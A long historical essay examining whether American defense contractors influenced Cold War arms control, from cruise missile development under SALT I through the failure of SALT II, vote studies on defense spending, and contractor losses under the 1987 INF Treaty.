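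A subsonic missile takes hours to cover a long distance, and small steering errors add up on the way. To correct them, designers had the missile check its position against the shape of the land. Before the flight, planners chose strips of ground along the route, divided each strip into squares and recorded the average height of every square. As the missile crossed a strip, a radar altimeter measured the ground below. A computer compared the readings with its stored map, worked out how far the missile had strayed and corrected the course. It could hold up to 20 of these maps. Engineers expected the missile to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target. In tests it flew more than 2,000 miles.

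Cruise missiles undermined the method of counting launchers because any submarine with torpedo tubes might be one. Neither a satellite photograph nor a test flight reliably shows how far a cruise missile can travel or which type of warhead it carries.

By early 1975 the Soviet Union was deeply worried about the American cruise missile, which should have made it an excellent bargaining chip. But Huisken describes how American negotiators became less free to give it up as officials in the United States and its NATO allies saw more uses for it. In 1976 the Pentagon reassigned the submarine-launched version to targets in the European theater, and in 1977 it began a ground-launched version.

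The largest use of cruise missiles followed President Carter's cancellation of the B-1 in 1977, when his administration turned to cruise missiles launched from existing B-52 bombers. The Interim Agreement did not cover bombers, so no treaty limit required the decision. Rockwell lost its production work because Carter chose one permitted weapon over another. The cancellation also showed that a promise of weapons was unreliable over time. The Joint Chiefs could not take back the support they had given in 1972, while the B-1 needed new money every year and then the approval of a new president.

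Boeing offered the AGM-86B for the B-52s, and General Dynamics offered the AGM-109, an air-launched version of its Tomahawk submarine missile. Boeing won in 1980, but General Dynamics still had the submarine and ground versions. Both firms' missiles used the same engine and guidance system, so the suppliers of those parts had a customer whichever firm won.

### Whether the treaty moved the money

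McGovern called the SALT talks largely irrelevant to MIRVs and to improvements in accuracy, which implies that both would have happened anyway. The Department of Defense history holds instead that the agreement made the arms race worse by allowing modernization and ignoring MIRVs.

For American MIRVs, the dates support McGovern. Formal talks opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, and the briefing notes show that the Navy's program to put MIRVs on Poseidon was already active by then. An agreement signed in 1972 cannot have caused that program. Ted Greenwood's history of the program, *Making the MIRV*, credits several motives, which fits the weapon's several advantages. MIRVs could overwhelm a missile defense and let the same force cover more targets, without requiring new silos or submarines.

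The freeze also did not push American money out of launchers, because nobody was planning to spend it there. Kissinger's office wrote that the United States did not intend to build more land-based missiles and could not compete with the Soviet Union in numbers until 1978. A limit can shift spending to other weapons only if the restricted activity is still being funded, and American ICBM makers had already stopped adding launchers.

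In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John D. Maurer argues instead that governments seeking advantage can use an agreement to move competition from quantity to quality, where they expect to win. His detailed case is the ABM Treaty, and he shows that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had great faith in American electronics, computing and precision manufacturing. The Interim Agreement also fits his argument well. According to the briefing notes, it would interrupt Soviet programs and "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". The notes also described the agreements as tailored to the American force structure.

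But those notes were written to sell the agreements, and Nixon was less confident in private. He told Rogers that the United States had had no leverage in offensive weapons, and that the deal was no better for Washington than for Moscow. His account suggests that the agreement was less a plan to steer the competition than the best use of a weak position. Both could be true, since officials who could not get more launchers from Congress had good reason to freeze Soviet launchers and protect the programs in which the United States led. On either account, government officials chose what to leave unlimited, and the companies benefited without having to make that choice themselves.

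The cruise missile comes closer to being an example of a treaty causing substitution. Designers had begun to reconsider cruise missiles in 1971 or 1972, so the technology did not depend on the agreement. But the timing of Laird's request, his conditions for supporting SALT and the wish for something to trade all tie the start of the program to the talks. Without the talks, the United States might still have developed the missile, though probably later and with a clearer purpose.

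The strongest example of a rule that steered weapons makers toward a particular product is Soviet. From September 1977 the negotiators discussed a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles, of which at most 1,200 could be ballistic missiles. A country that wanted to use its full allowance had to fill the last 120 places with bombers that carried cruise missiles. Huisken thought this virtually assured that the Soviet Union would modernize its bombers and eventually arm them with cruise missiles. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviet Union had been testing an air-launched cruise missile over about 750 miles. But the timing weakens even this example, because Huisken judged that Moscow had committed itself to new cruise missiles in 1975 or 1976, before the negotiators discussed the rule.

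## Who stopped SALT II in 1979

The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on June 18, 1979, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved it in November by 9 votes to 6. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate's consideration. In the narrowest sense, Carter stopped it himself. Historians disagree about whether it would have passed without the invasion. There is little evidence that weapons makers worked against it.

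SALT II's opponents prevented its ratification, but the United States still observed its limits. Oyos, in an article for *American Diplomacy*, writes that Carter had enough influence to get the treaty observed without ratification, and that this continued under Ronald Reagan. Reagan had wanted to scrap the treaty, but according to Vaisse (2002), in *Register of the Committee on the Present Danger records*, he kept to its provisions until the period it specified ended in 1985.

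### The count in the Senate

The Foreign Relations Committee sorted proposed amendments by what they required of Moscow. Some only instructed the American government, for example about goals for the next talks. Others told the president to inform the Soviet Union of an American position. The administration worried about the "killer" amendments, which needed Soviet agreement and so would reopen the negotiations. The FAS Public Interest Report counted 8 of the 15 committee members as firmly against killer amendments. Senator Richard Lugar would not promise to support the treaty even if the committee accepted his own amendment.

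The administration hoped for about 53 firm votes, enough to defeat amendments on the floor, which took a simple majority, but 14 short of the 67 needed for consent if every senator voted. The arms control lobbying group that published the newsletter expected Carter to win the remaining votes by accepting a few changes that Moscow could tolerate. On November 26, a month before the invasion, it forecast that the treaty would probably pass in slightly altered form. Woolf later judged that the treaty probably lacked the votes even before the invasion, and Oyos considers the outcome too close to call.

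The Senate Armed Services Committee made it harder to win the votes for ratification. It had no formal authority over treaties, but it voted ten to zero, with seven members voting "present", to issue a report that in effect passed judgment on SALT II. Croker's *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* explains that the seven accepted hearings on the treaty but objected to any report. Croker was an Air Force colonel attending a State Department seminar while the dispute was ongoing.

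### The organized opposition

The best-known opponents belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, an invitation-only group that former officials founded in the autumn of 1976. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Eugene Rostow, a former under secretary of state, led it. The American Security Council, a foundation that promoted "peace through strength", aimed at a wider public. Its lobbying arm, the Coalition for Peace Through Strength, included 191 members of Congress, according to the International Relations Center's *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989), a hostile profile.

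Much of their case concerned Soviet power in general. The Committee's 1976 statement, quoted in the Journal of Civil Defense (1978), warned that the United States might face "bitter choices between war and acquiescence under pressure". Daniel Graham, a retired general, told a Senate subcommittee that as the Soviet advantage grew, the United States would be the country deterred from acting. They argued that the treaty was dangerous partly because it would make Americans feel safe. A speaker in the American Security Council's film *The SALT Syndrome* said that "euphoria" followed such agreements and that Congress then refused to spend more on conventional weapons.

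The opponents also doubted that anyone could check Soviet compliance, and the United States had just lost its monitoring stations in Iran. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, withheld judgment until experts briefed him in Washington. He then testified, in the hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), that no violation large enough to affect the strategic balance could escape detection.

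The opponents' favorite example was the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the treaty did not count although it could reach the United States on a one-way flight. Brezhnev had instead promised that it would not have an intercontinental role, and the Soviet Union was to build no more than 30 a year. In 1973, when Nitze represented the Pentagon at the talks, he tried to include the plane, but Henry Kissinger told the delegation to drop it. Croker did not consider the Backfire a major issue in SALT II. But most of the treaty was too technical for voters, and a senator could cite the bomber to explain a vote against it.

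The Committee's first large fight came in 1977, when Carter nominated Paul Warnke as chief negotiator. The Senate confirmed him by 58 votes to 40. The Committee had lost, but the 40 votes against him were six more than needed to defeat a treaty, as Platt pointed out in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (1982). Over the next two years the Committee issued pamphlets and commissioned polls. Its leaders met Carter and briefed representatives of military associations and women's organizations. Its staff tracked each senator's position on the treaty.

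According to Vaisse, drafts in the Committee's archive indicate that this private group was also closely involved in preparing the Armed Services Committee's official report on the treaty. This is better evidence of influence than the reach of *The SALT Syndrome*. Television stations showed the film more than 500 times, but nobody knows how many viewers changed their minds.

### Who paid for the campaign

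David Packard, Laird's former deputy and a founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, gave the Committee its start-up grant. By 1984 the Committee had a budget of $300,000 from 1,100 contributors, an average of about $270 each. It took no more than $10,000 a year from any one source, though 30 donors giving that much could have covered the whole budget.

This cap probably did not apply from the beginning. The International Relations Center reports that two foundations and a family trust connected with Richard Scaife, an heir to an oil fortune, gave the Committee a total of $300,000 between 1973 and 1981. The Committee did not exist before 1976, so three donors each giving the maximum of $10,000 a year through 1981 would have given only $180,000. Either the cap came later, it had exceptions, or the reported total is wrong.

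Whether the Committee refused money from defense contractors remains unsettled. A cap on donations reduces any one donor's influence but does not exclude an industry. The profile mentions no ban on contractors' money and refers to the Committee's "defense industrial membership", but whoever wrote it had little reason to publicize a rule that made the Committee look independent. The Committee's financial and fundraising records, now at the Hoover Institution, would probably settle the question.

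Other groups had more to spend. The American Security Council, the Conservative Caucus and the American Conservative Union together spent almost $4 million against SALT II. Frank Barnett, who ran the National Strategy Information Center, wrote to Rostow in 1976 that his center had received $1 million for an "all-out effort" to meet the Soviet threat. The center's usual backers were the Scaife family, but Michaels (2017), in *Waging “Protracted Conflict” Behind the Scenes*, could not find the source of that $1 million. He suggested the whole movement's funding as a subject for future research.

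Michaels traces the movement to the 1950s, when Barnett began bringing together officers, scholars and wealthy donors who rejected coexistence with the Soviet Union. Barnett admired Lenin's methods of organization and thought anti-communists should copy them. Members of the movement had been arguing against coexistence for two decades before SALT II, so they cannot have first come together over the treaty's effect on contracts.

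### What the weapons companies did

None of these accounts describes Lockheed, Boeing, General Dynamics or Rockwell campaigning against SALT II. But they focus on the White House, the Senate and the activists, so a company could have lobbied quietly without appearing in them. The witness list for four days of the Foreign Relations Committee's hearings in July and August is slightly better evidence that contractors did not campaign. It consists of serving and former officials, military commanders and professors, with nobody appearing for a weapons company, though contractors could still have lobbied senators privately.

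The companies also had little to lose. When the two sides exchanged figures in June 1979, the United States had 2,283 missile launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,504. The treaty's ceiling of 2,250 would have required the United States to give up only 33 and the Soviet Union about 250. Warheads could still multiply, as they had under SALT I. Senator George McGovern calculated that by the time SALT II expired, both sides would have more than tripled their warheads since before the talks. A protocol to the treaty delayed the deployment of some long-range cruise missiles for three years, but Boeing and General Dynamics went on developing theirs.

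Carter's decisions cost the industry more than the treaty would have. He canceled Rockwell's B-1 and closed the production line for Boeing's Minuteman III. Neither company could have recovered that work by persuading senators to reject SALT II.

The Committee's founding board shows how hard it is to separate industry from ideology. Besides Packard, it included a former chairman of Honeywell and a former executive of Olin, companies that also did military work. It also had two partners from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the head of the insurance company Prudential and the chairman of Reader's Digest. Lane Kirkland, the leader of the main American trade union federation, belonged to the Committee too. The International Relations Center's list of industry representatives on the board includes nobody from Lockheed, Boeing, General Dynamics or Rockwell.

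Packard had at least two possible motives. Higher military spending might have helped his electronics company, and as a former Pentagon official he might sincerely have feared Soviet missiles. His gift doesn't show which motive he had. John Foster, who had promoted Sentinel and the cruise missile while in government, also joined the Committee. A better test would be whether donors with military contracts gave more, or demanded different things, than donors without them, but nobody can run it without the Committee's donor records. Studies of recorded votes, such as Frank Wayman's, can't directly examine the Senate's decision on SALT II because the Senate didn't vote on the treaty.

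### The MX and higher defense spending

Contractors could profit from the argument over the treaty without opposing it, because the critics demanded more military spending and new strategic weapons as well as changes to the text. One senator, in a speech that appeared in Imprimis' *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979), promised to bring up the country's whole defense posture on the Senate floor. He thought it made no sense to consider SALT II "in a vacuum".

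Oyos writes that the White House promised to increase spending on conventional forces, partly to gain the military's support for the treaty. Carter also pressed Congress and the NATO allies to raise military spending by 3 percent a year above inflation for five years, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The American defense budget for 1980 was over $130 billion. After five such increases, it would have been about 16 percent larger, or roughly $21 billion a year more in 1980 prices.

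It is less certain that the MX missile was one of the concessions Carter made to win support for SALT II. His decision to develop it helped answer the charge that the treaty would leave American missiles open to a first strike. But Oyos writes that Carter wanted to maintain a rough balance with Soviet forces, and names no officer or senator who withheld support until Carter approved the missile. The MX also mattered because of what had happened after SALT I. Admiral Moorer had listed it among the new weapons that persuaded him to support the 1972 agreement. Another speaker in *The SALT Syndrome*, in the excerpt that circulates as *The United States and SALT*, complained that every program promised in return for SALT I had since been canceled, delayed or stretched out. People who believed this had good reason to want new weapons funded before they supported SALT II.

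Some opponents were not open to such a bargain. Carter's officials included several of Henry Jackson's recommendations in their first proposal to Moscow. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed to meet Jackson's subcommittee every two weeks, and Carter reappointed General Edward Rowny, Jackson's choice, to the delegation. Jackson still opposed the treaty. Rowny later left the delegation and testified against the treaty before the Foreign Relations Committee.

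### Platt's case against Carter

Platt, an analyst at the Rand Corporation, described two common explanations for the treaty's failure. Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger argued that the treaty's terms were bad for the United States. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, blamed Soviet conduct abroad and said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a region in the Horn of Africa where Moscow had intervened. Platt thought both explanations understated how badly the administration had handled the politics.

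His main complaint was that for two years officials presented SALT II as a modest improvement and a step toward more important talks. This was honest, but it drew attention to the treaty's shortcomings and gave liberal senators such as McGovern little reason to defend it. Before the signing, the administration did not let Pentagon officials at assistant secretary level or above argue for the treaty in public. It sent technical experts to brief undecided senators, and one southern senator said afterwards that it was no wonder SALT was in trouble. In 1978 Carter campaigned against Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, soon after Baker had helped him pass the Panama Canal treaties.

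Platt also collected polls that show how support fell. The Gallup figures cover only people whom the pollsters considered informed about the treaty.

| Poll | Date | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News/Associated Press | April 1979 | 72% | 19% |
| NBC News/Associated Press | July 1979 | 50% | 40% |
| NBC News/Associated Press | September 1979 | 43% | 50% |
| Gallup | March 1979 | 27% | 9% |
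| Gallup | March 1980 | 26% | 26% |

The timing makes it hard to blame the decline in public support on Soviet conduct alone. The Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa came before the April poll, in which 72 percent still favored the treaty. Most of the decline had happened by July, before the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba damaged the treaty's prospects in September and months before the invasion of Afghanistan.

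Platt does not discuss how the Gallup results changed between 1979 and 1980. The informed group grew, but the share in favor hardly moved while the share opposed almost tripled. These seem to be shares of everyone interviewed, because with the 9 percent who had no opinion each time, they add up to 45 percent in 1979 and 61 percent in 1980. On balance, people who learned about the treaty during that year seem to have ended up against it. The opponents' campaign was meant to achieve this, but the same people could have learned about SALT II from the hearings or the news. Support for a stronger military was also growing. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the country spent too little on defense rose from 32 percent in 1978 to 51 percent in 1981.

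Platt's evidence is weakest for his suggestion that better lobbying would have won over particular senators. He admits that Baker, who wanted to be president, might have voted no whatever Carter did. He also compares Carter unfavorably with Nixon, who got SALT I through easily. But Nixon had the Pentagon's endorsement and a public more willing to accept equality with Moscow. Oyos adds that Vietnam and Watergate had weakened the presidency before Carter took office.

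Platt is more convincing about delay. In March 1977 Carter proposed much deeper cuts than his predecessors had discussed, and Moscow rejected them at once. The final treaty was largely based on what President Ford and Brezhnev had agreed in 1974. Brzezinski later speculated that the Senate would probably have approved SALT II if the negotiators had finished 8 to 12 months earlier. He was not simply defending his own record, because he had served in the administration that caused some of the delay. An earlier vote would have come before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and probably before most of the fall in the polls. The opponents had people, money and a sympathetic Senate committee, and the long negotiations gave them time to use these advantages. The treaty could therefore have failed even if contractors had done nothing.

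## Whether defense contracts and donations changed votes in Congress

The Senate never voted on SALT II, but Congress voted on weapons and arms control many times during and after the Cold War, and those votes can be used to test the iron triangle. If contractors had the power that Gordon Adams described, legislators with large contracts in their states or districts, or large donations from contractors, should have supported weapons more often than colleagues with similar politics who had neither. Political scientists have looked for this pattern since about 1970. Most found that ideology predicted votes far better than contracts did, but the evidence on donations is more mixed.

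### Turning votes into numbers

A researcher chooses a set of roll-call votes, which record each legislator's choice by name, and scores every legislator on them, for example 1 for supporting a weapon and 0 for opposing it. The researcher then collects each legislator's party, a measure of ideology, the value of defense contracts in the state or district, and sometimes the donations received. A statistical method called regression estimates how much each factor predicts the score when the others are held constant.

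The usual measure of ideology also comes from votes. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobbying group, picks 20 votes each year and rates legislators by how often they took the liberal side (Jarvis 2001, *The Phantom Menace*). Another measure, NOMINATE, uses nearly all recorded votes and places legislators who vote alike close together on a scale from liberal to conservative.

Deciding whether a vote supported a weapons program takes judgment. On August 12, 1986, the House considered how much to authorize for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile defense program. The pending bill allowed $3.4 billion. Members rejected a cut to $1 billion by 302 to 114, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 737*. They also rejected a cut to $3.25 billion, by 218 to 196 in Voteview's entry for Vote 738, and then accepted a cut to $2.85 billion, by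 239 to 176 in Voteview's entry for Vote 739. The House has 435 members, so at least 22 opposed the cut to $3.25 billion but supported the cut to $2.85 billion. A researcher who counted every vote against a cut as support for missile defense would misclassify those members on Vote 738.

### Ideology in the Senate, 1968 to 1983

In an early study, James Clotfelter compared 11 defense votes from 1969 with the military presence in each senator's state. According to *In Defense of Homeland, Pork, or Ideology?* (Byers 2006), an undergraduate thesis, he found only a weak link between prime contracts and votes, which could easily have been due to chance. The link between Defense Department employment and votes was stronger and unlikely to be due to chance. But Clotfelter looked at one factor at a time, so he couldn't rule out that states with many military employees may have elected more conservative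 senators.

*The ABM Issue in the Senate, 1968–1970* (Bernstein and Anthony, 1974) compared three explanations for senators' positions on missile defense: ideology, party and the economic benefit their states might get. Ideology explained those positions clearly better than the other two, and its influence grew each year. The most persuasive evidence is that virtually all the senators who changed sides moved from a position that did not fit their ideology to one that did, while nearly everyone whose position already fitted kept it. If contracts had decided the matter, the senators who switched should have moved toward their states' economic interests.

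Wayman's *Arms Control and Strategic Arms Voting in the U.S. Senate* (1985) covered a longer period, from 1967 to 1983. He found that senators still in office at the end of the 1970s took the same side on SALT II as they had on limiting ABM systems a decade earlier. For SALT II, he must have relied on related votes rather than a vote on the treaty itself.

Wayman also compared senators with their predecessors and with the other senator from the same state. Two senators from one state represent the same factories and bases, so they should usually agree if contracts determine votes. But one senator's position was a poor guide to the other's. This is strong evidence against the contractor explanation because it does not depend on estimating what a contract is worth to a state. Wayman concluded that signs of the military-industrial complex were at best weakly associated with senators' positions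 in the 1970s.

Wayman did find signs that donations from defense-related political action committees (PACs) had a modest effect in the early 1980s. PACs collect contributions, often from a company's employees, and give them to candidates. This finding made him concerned about the future, although the rest of his evidence weakened his belief in the military-industrial complex.

James Lindsay, in his 1990 work on strategic weapons votes, gave local pressure a larger role. He held that members follow their ideology "as long as the cost of doing so is not prohibitive", as quoted in Wattier and Tatalovich's *Senate Voting on Abortion Legislation Over Two Decades*. Senator Henry Jackson's conduct over the Seattle missile defense site fits this description.

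### Studies that found local benefits mattered

*Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (Bartels 1991) found a larger effect of Pentagon spending in the House. Bartels used three votes on the 1982 defense budget, the first full budget of the Reagan buildup, to estimate how much each of 108 representatives wanted to spend. If one state received $1,000 more per person from the Pentagon than another, its representatives wanted about $7.7 billion more for defense, out of a total of just under $200 billion.

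That difference between states is very large, since the whole appropriation came to less than $900 per American. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about half a billion dollars to $15 billion. Bartels had spending figures only for states, so California representatives from farming districts got the same figure as those whose constituents built missiles.

Public opinion had a clearer effect. A one-point difference on a seven-point scale of support for defense spending corresponded to almost $13 billion. Bartels pointed out that Pentagon money also shapes local opinion, which would make its total influence larger than the $7.7 billion figure indicates. But he accounted for each representative's party and not separately for ideology, so some of the apparent effect of money could come from conservative places that both attracted military spending and elected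 conservative members. His figure also includes military salaries, so it reflects the influence of bases as well as contractors.

Another objection to the ideology studies is that they defined economic interest too narrowly. *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008), which uses key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, argues that voters have a stake in the broader goals of security policy as well as in military contracts. For instance, a state that exports heavily to Western Europe gains from defending the region even if it makes no weapons. Economic interests could therefore help explain votes, but this would not support the claim that contractors influenced them.

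Some newer evidence also points to local influence. *Breaking Rank* (Klein, 2018), another undergraduate thesis, examined House votes on defense authorization bills since the Cold War. Party seemed to have become more important and ideology remained a strong predictor, but together they left much unexplained. Klein found evidence that defense interests in the district explained part of the rest.

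### Missile defense after the Cold War

Jarvis distinguished between voting for missile defense on the floor in the 1990s and cosponsoring a missile defense bill, which means signing on as an official supporter. He expected donations to matter more for cosponsorship, because a legislator's campaign opponents can gain much more from attacking a floor vote than from attacking a name on a bill that never passed.

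Party and ideology predicted floor votes almost entirely. Neither donations nor local missile defense contracts had a detectable effect on those votes in either chamber. In the House, however, donations were the only significant predictor of cosponsorship. On a scale from 0 to 1, the member who received the most money from defense PACs scored about 0.5 higher than a member who received none, with other factors held equal. The effect appeared in both parties. No such effect appeared in the Senate as a whole, though a smaller one appeared among Senate Democrats.

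Jarvis thought donations led members who already favored missile defense to work harder for it, which Richard Hall and Wayman had also found in 1990. But all his factors together accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in House cosponsorship. He also averaged each member's donations over the decade, so some of the money probably arrived after the member had cosponsored the bill. In that case, contractors may have been rewarding existing supporters.

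His test of local contracts was weak too, because on any one bill only 14 of the 100 senators came from states he counted as having an interest. Republican senators also supported missile defense almost unanimously, so there was little difference in their votes for contracts to explain.

Byers had the same difficulty with three Senate votes in June 2004, two years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The first was on an amendment by Barbara Boxer of California that would have allowed deployment of the main missile defense system only after realistic tests. It failed 42 to 57. Conservative senators and members of the Armed Services Committee were much more likely to oppose it. The value of defense contracts in a senator's state made no significant difference, whether Byers counted all contracts or only those for missile defense. In the two later votes, the parties were mostly responding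 to each other. Byers added that senators trade favors, so a contract could gain votes from senators whose own states had no share in it.

### Donations and committee seats

Advocacy groups often treat a donation followed by a favorable vote as evidence of influence. In 2022, Public Citizen's *Military-Industrial Complex Clinches Nearly 450,000% Return on Investment* reported that the arms industry had given $10.2 million to members of the two armed services committees during that election cycle. The House committee then voted to add $37.5 billion to the president's defense request, and the Senate committee voted to add $45 billion. The larger sum is about 4,400 times the donations, which is apparently the source of the group's percentage. That calculation attributes the entire increase to the contractors, although Russia had invaded Ukraine a few months earlier and many members would have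 voted for the increase anyway.

Contractors direct their donations to members of the armed services committees. Responsible Statecraft found that seven of the top ten House recipients of arms industry money in the 2024 election cycle sat on the House Armed Services Committee, and six of the top ten Senate recipients sat on its Senate counterpart. The largest Senate recipient was that committee's chairman, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, with more than $590,000. Twenty years earlier, Reed had sponsored one of the amendments Byers studied, a proposal to withhold missile defense money until the Pentagon reported on testing. His position seems to explain the donations better than his voting record does.

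Susie Lee of Nevada, who sits on the House defense appropriations subcommittee, is a more recent example. She accepted $73,000 from contractors' PACs in the first three months of 2026, according to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War*. Her spokesperson said she had voted twice to remove American troops from hostilities. Contractors that donate may gain her attention, or her help with a particular program, without gaining her vote on war.

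### What the vote studies miss

Simply comparing the votes of senators from states with and without defense contracts can mislead. Suppose a Senate has 50 hawks and 50 doves, and 90% of the hawks and 10% of the doves vote for a new missile, whether or not their states have contracts. Suppose also that hawks seek seats on defense committees and steer contracts to their states, so that 30 of the 40 senators from contract states are hawks.

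| | Hawks voting yes | Doves voting yes | All voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with contracts | 27 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| States without contracts | 18 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 22 of 60 (37%) |

Senators from states with contracts support the missile almost twice as often as other senators. Researchers control for ideology because comparing senators with similar views on defense shows that no contract has changed a vote.

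But the same table could also fit a Senate in which contracts matter a great deal. Suppose that half the hawks from contract states began as doves and became reliable supporters of weapons because their voters built weapons. Their ideology scores would now record them as hawks, so controlling for ideology would hide the contracts' effect. John Jackson and John Kingdon made a related criticism in 1992, quoted by Wattier and Tatalovich, that using interest-group ratings to predict votes is "explaining votes with votes". Wayman's comparison of senators from the same state is a partial answer, since contracts that turned one senator into a hawk should have had the same effect on the other.

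Contracts can also be too widespread for a regression to detect their effect. When subcontracts reach most states, comparing senators reveals little about how much the jobs influence votes overall.

Some decisions never produce a recorded vote. Committees add or drop programs before a bill reaches the floor, and a senator who expects to lose may not offer an amendment. Lindsay (1991), in *Congress and Nuclear Weapons*, partly addressed this problem by studying votes together with committee behavior and detailed histories of four programs, including the Trident submarine and the MX missile. He found that Congress's influence over nuclear weapons had grown dramatically since the 1960s. Even so, much of the work of choosing a weapon and a company to build it takes place inside the Pentagon.

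Contractors' political connections seem to matter more in the awarding of contracts than in congressional votes. Ağca and Igan (2015) compared defense contracts before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which raised military spending for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Contracts nearly doubled in size for firms that lobbied or had politically connected board members, and grew by less than 10 percent for other firms. Contracts from other federal agencies showed no similar effect. A study of roll-call votes would not have detected this difference between connected and other firms. Connections might not explain all of it, because connected firms may also have been the established suppliers of what the Pentagon suddenly needed.

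The industry also employs many people who know how these decisions are made. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024) counted 869 lobbyists, 627 of whom had previously worked for a member of Congress, a congressional committee or a federal agency.

### How far the iron triangle survives

The vote studies are strong evidence against the idea that contractors could control the Senate floor through jobs and donations. Researchers using different votes and methods mostly found that ideology or party mattered much more, and the best evidence that donations had an effect concerns cosponsorship rather than votes. The studies provide much less evidence about Adams's central claim, that the triangle shuts outsiders out of weapons policy. The findings on contracts after 2001 are consistent with that claim, but they concern which firms got the money, not whether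 the country needed the weapons.

For arms control treaties, the most important finding is that contracts and donations had only a weak effect on floor votes. Blocking a treaty can take 34 senators, who must vote no in public on an issue where most of them already have firm views. Nothing in these studies suggests that contractors could secure those votes. They might still influence a treaty earlier, by helping to shape what the Pentagon will accept or which weapons it demands in return.

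## Why missile makers barely resisted the INF Treaty of 1987

American missile makers had more reason to fight the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty than any earlier agreement on offensive weapons. SALT I had left their current work almost untouched, whereas the INF Treaty abolished two new American missiles, one of them still in production, and allowed Soviet inspectors to watch the gate of a private factory in Utah for thirteen years. Yet there is little sign that any contractor campaigned against it, and the Senate consented by 93 votes to 5, according to The Reagan Vision's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)*.

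### Two missiles and their makers

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including those with conventional warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The two countries had three years from June 1, 1988 to explode, crush or cut up their banned missiles. The United States destroyed its first in September 1988 at an Army ammunition plant in Texas. By May 1991 inspectors had watched the two countries destroy 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to an inspection history that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

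Some of the American missiles covered by the treaty were old Pershing Ias, which the Army had already replaced. The treaty mattered to industry because of two newer weapons, the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile. The Army kept 108 Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles with a range of about 1,800 kilometers, in West Germany. The Air Force had the cruise missile in four NATO countries and was about to send it to a fifth. Most of the figures below come from *Implications of the INF Treaty* (Arkin, Norris and Cochran, 1987), a working paper for an environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals.

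| | Pershing II | Ground-launched cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | Martin Marietta, Orlando | General Dynamics, San Diego |
| Number the Pentagon planned to buy | 758 at first, later cut to about 288 | 602 |
| Operational in Europe, December 1987 | 108 | 256 |
| Production in December 1987 | Rocket motors finished in June | Still at full rate |

The government had already paid for the missiles it destroyed, so destroying them took no money back from the companies. A contractor could lose only future orders for missiles, spare parts and upgrades.

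Martin Marietta had few future orders to lose. The Army had wanted spare Pershing IIs to reload its launchers, but the West German government objected and Washington dropped the reloads in 1982. More cuts followed. Hercules, the subcontractor in Magna, Utah, stopped making the missile's motors six months before the signing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Decisions unrelated to the treaty cut about 470 Pershing IIs from the original plan, and the treaty itself cut few or none.

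General Dynamics was in a different position because the Air Force was still buying its cruise missile. Of the 602 missiles planned, Arkin and colleagues expected the treaty to destroy about 350 and leave roughly 250 unbuilt, depending on when the Senate acted. The company also made the vehicle that launched the missile, and that vehicle had no use on ships or submarines.

But the missile was nearly identical to the Navy's Tomahawk. The INF ban depended on where a missile was launched from, so General Dynamics could keep making almost the same product for the Navy. In 1991 the Pentagon ordered 160 Tomahawks from the company's Convair division for $188 million and another 208 for $181 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Convair Gets Big Order to Replace Tomahawk Missiles Used in War*. At those prices, 250 missiles would have been worth between about $220 million and $290 million.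 The larger order replaced missiles fired in the Gulf War, which nobody could have foreseen in 1987. But two ordinary years of Navy orders would still have more than made up for the lost orders. McDonnell Douglas, the Navy's other Tomahawk supplier, had the same protection.

This substitution was easy because the company did not have to invent a new weapon or find a new customer. Other replacements were less certain. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Treaty to Bring Pressure for New NATO Arms*) that the treaty would increase pressure for more air- and sea-launched cruise missiles, but that deploying them might look like evasion. Arkin and colleagues thought that NATO's only real option was to improve its nuclear-armed aircraft. The Army wanted a successor to Lance, a short-range missile, but contractors could not count on that work because Congress had restricted the successor's development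 and West Germans disliked weapons that could hit only German soil.

### Sales, share prices and jobs

The Pershing II was only a small part of Martin Marietta's business. A White House briefing file in the Reagan Library's *11/24/1987 Denver* gives the company's 1986 sales as $4.75 billion. In 1977 the GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated that the whole program would cost about $1 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $100 million a year, or about 2 percent of the company's 1986 sales. The estimate was made before production and was probably too low, but it also includes money for other firms and the Army's own costs. If the true figure was three times as high and Martin Marietta received all of it, the share would still have been only about 6 percent.

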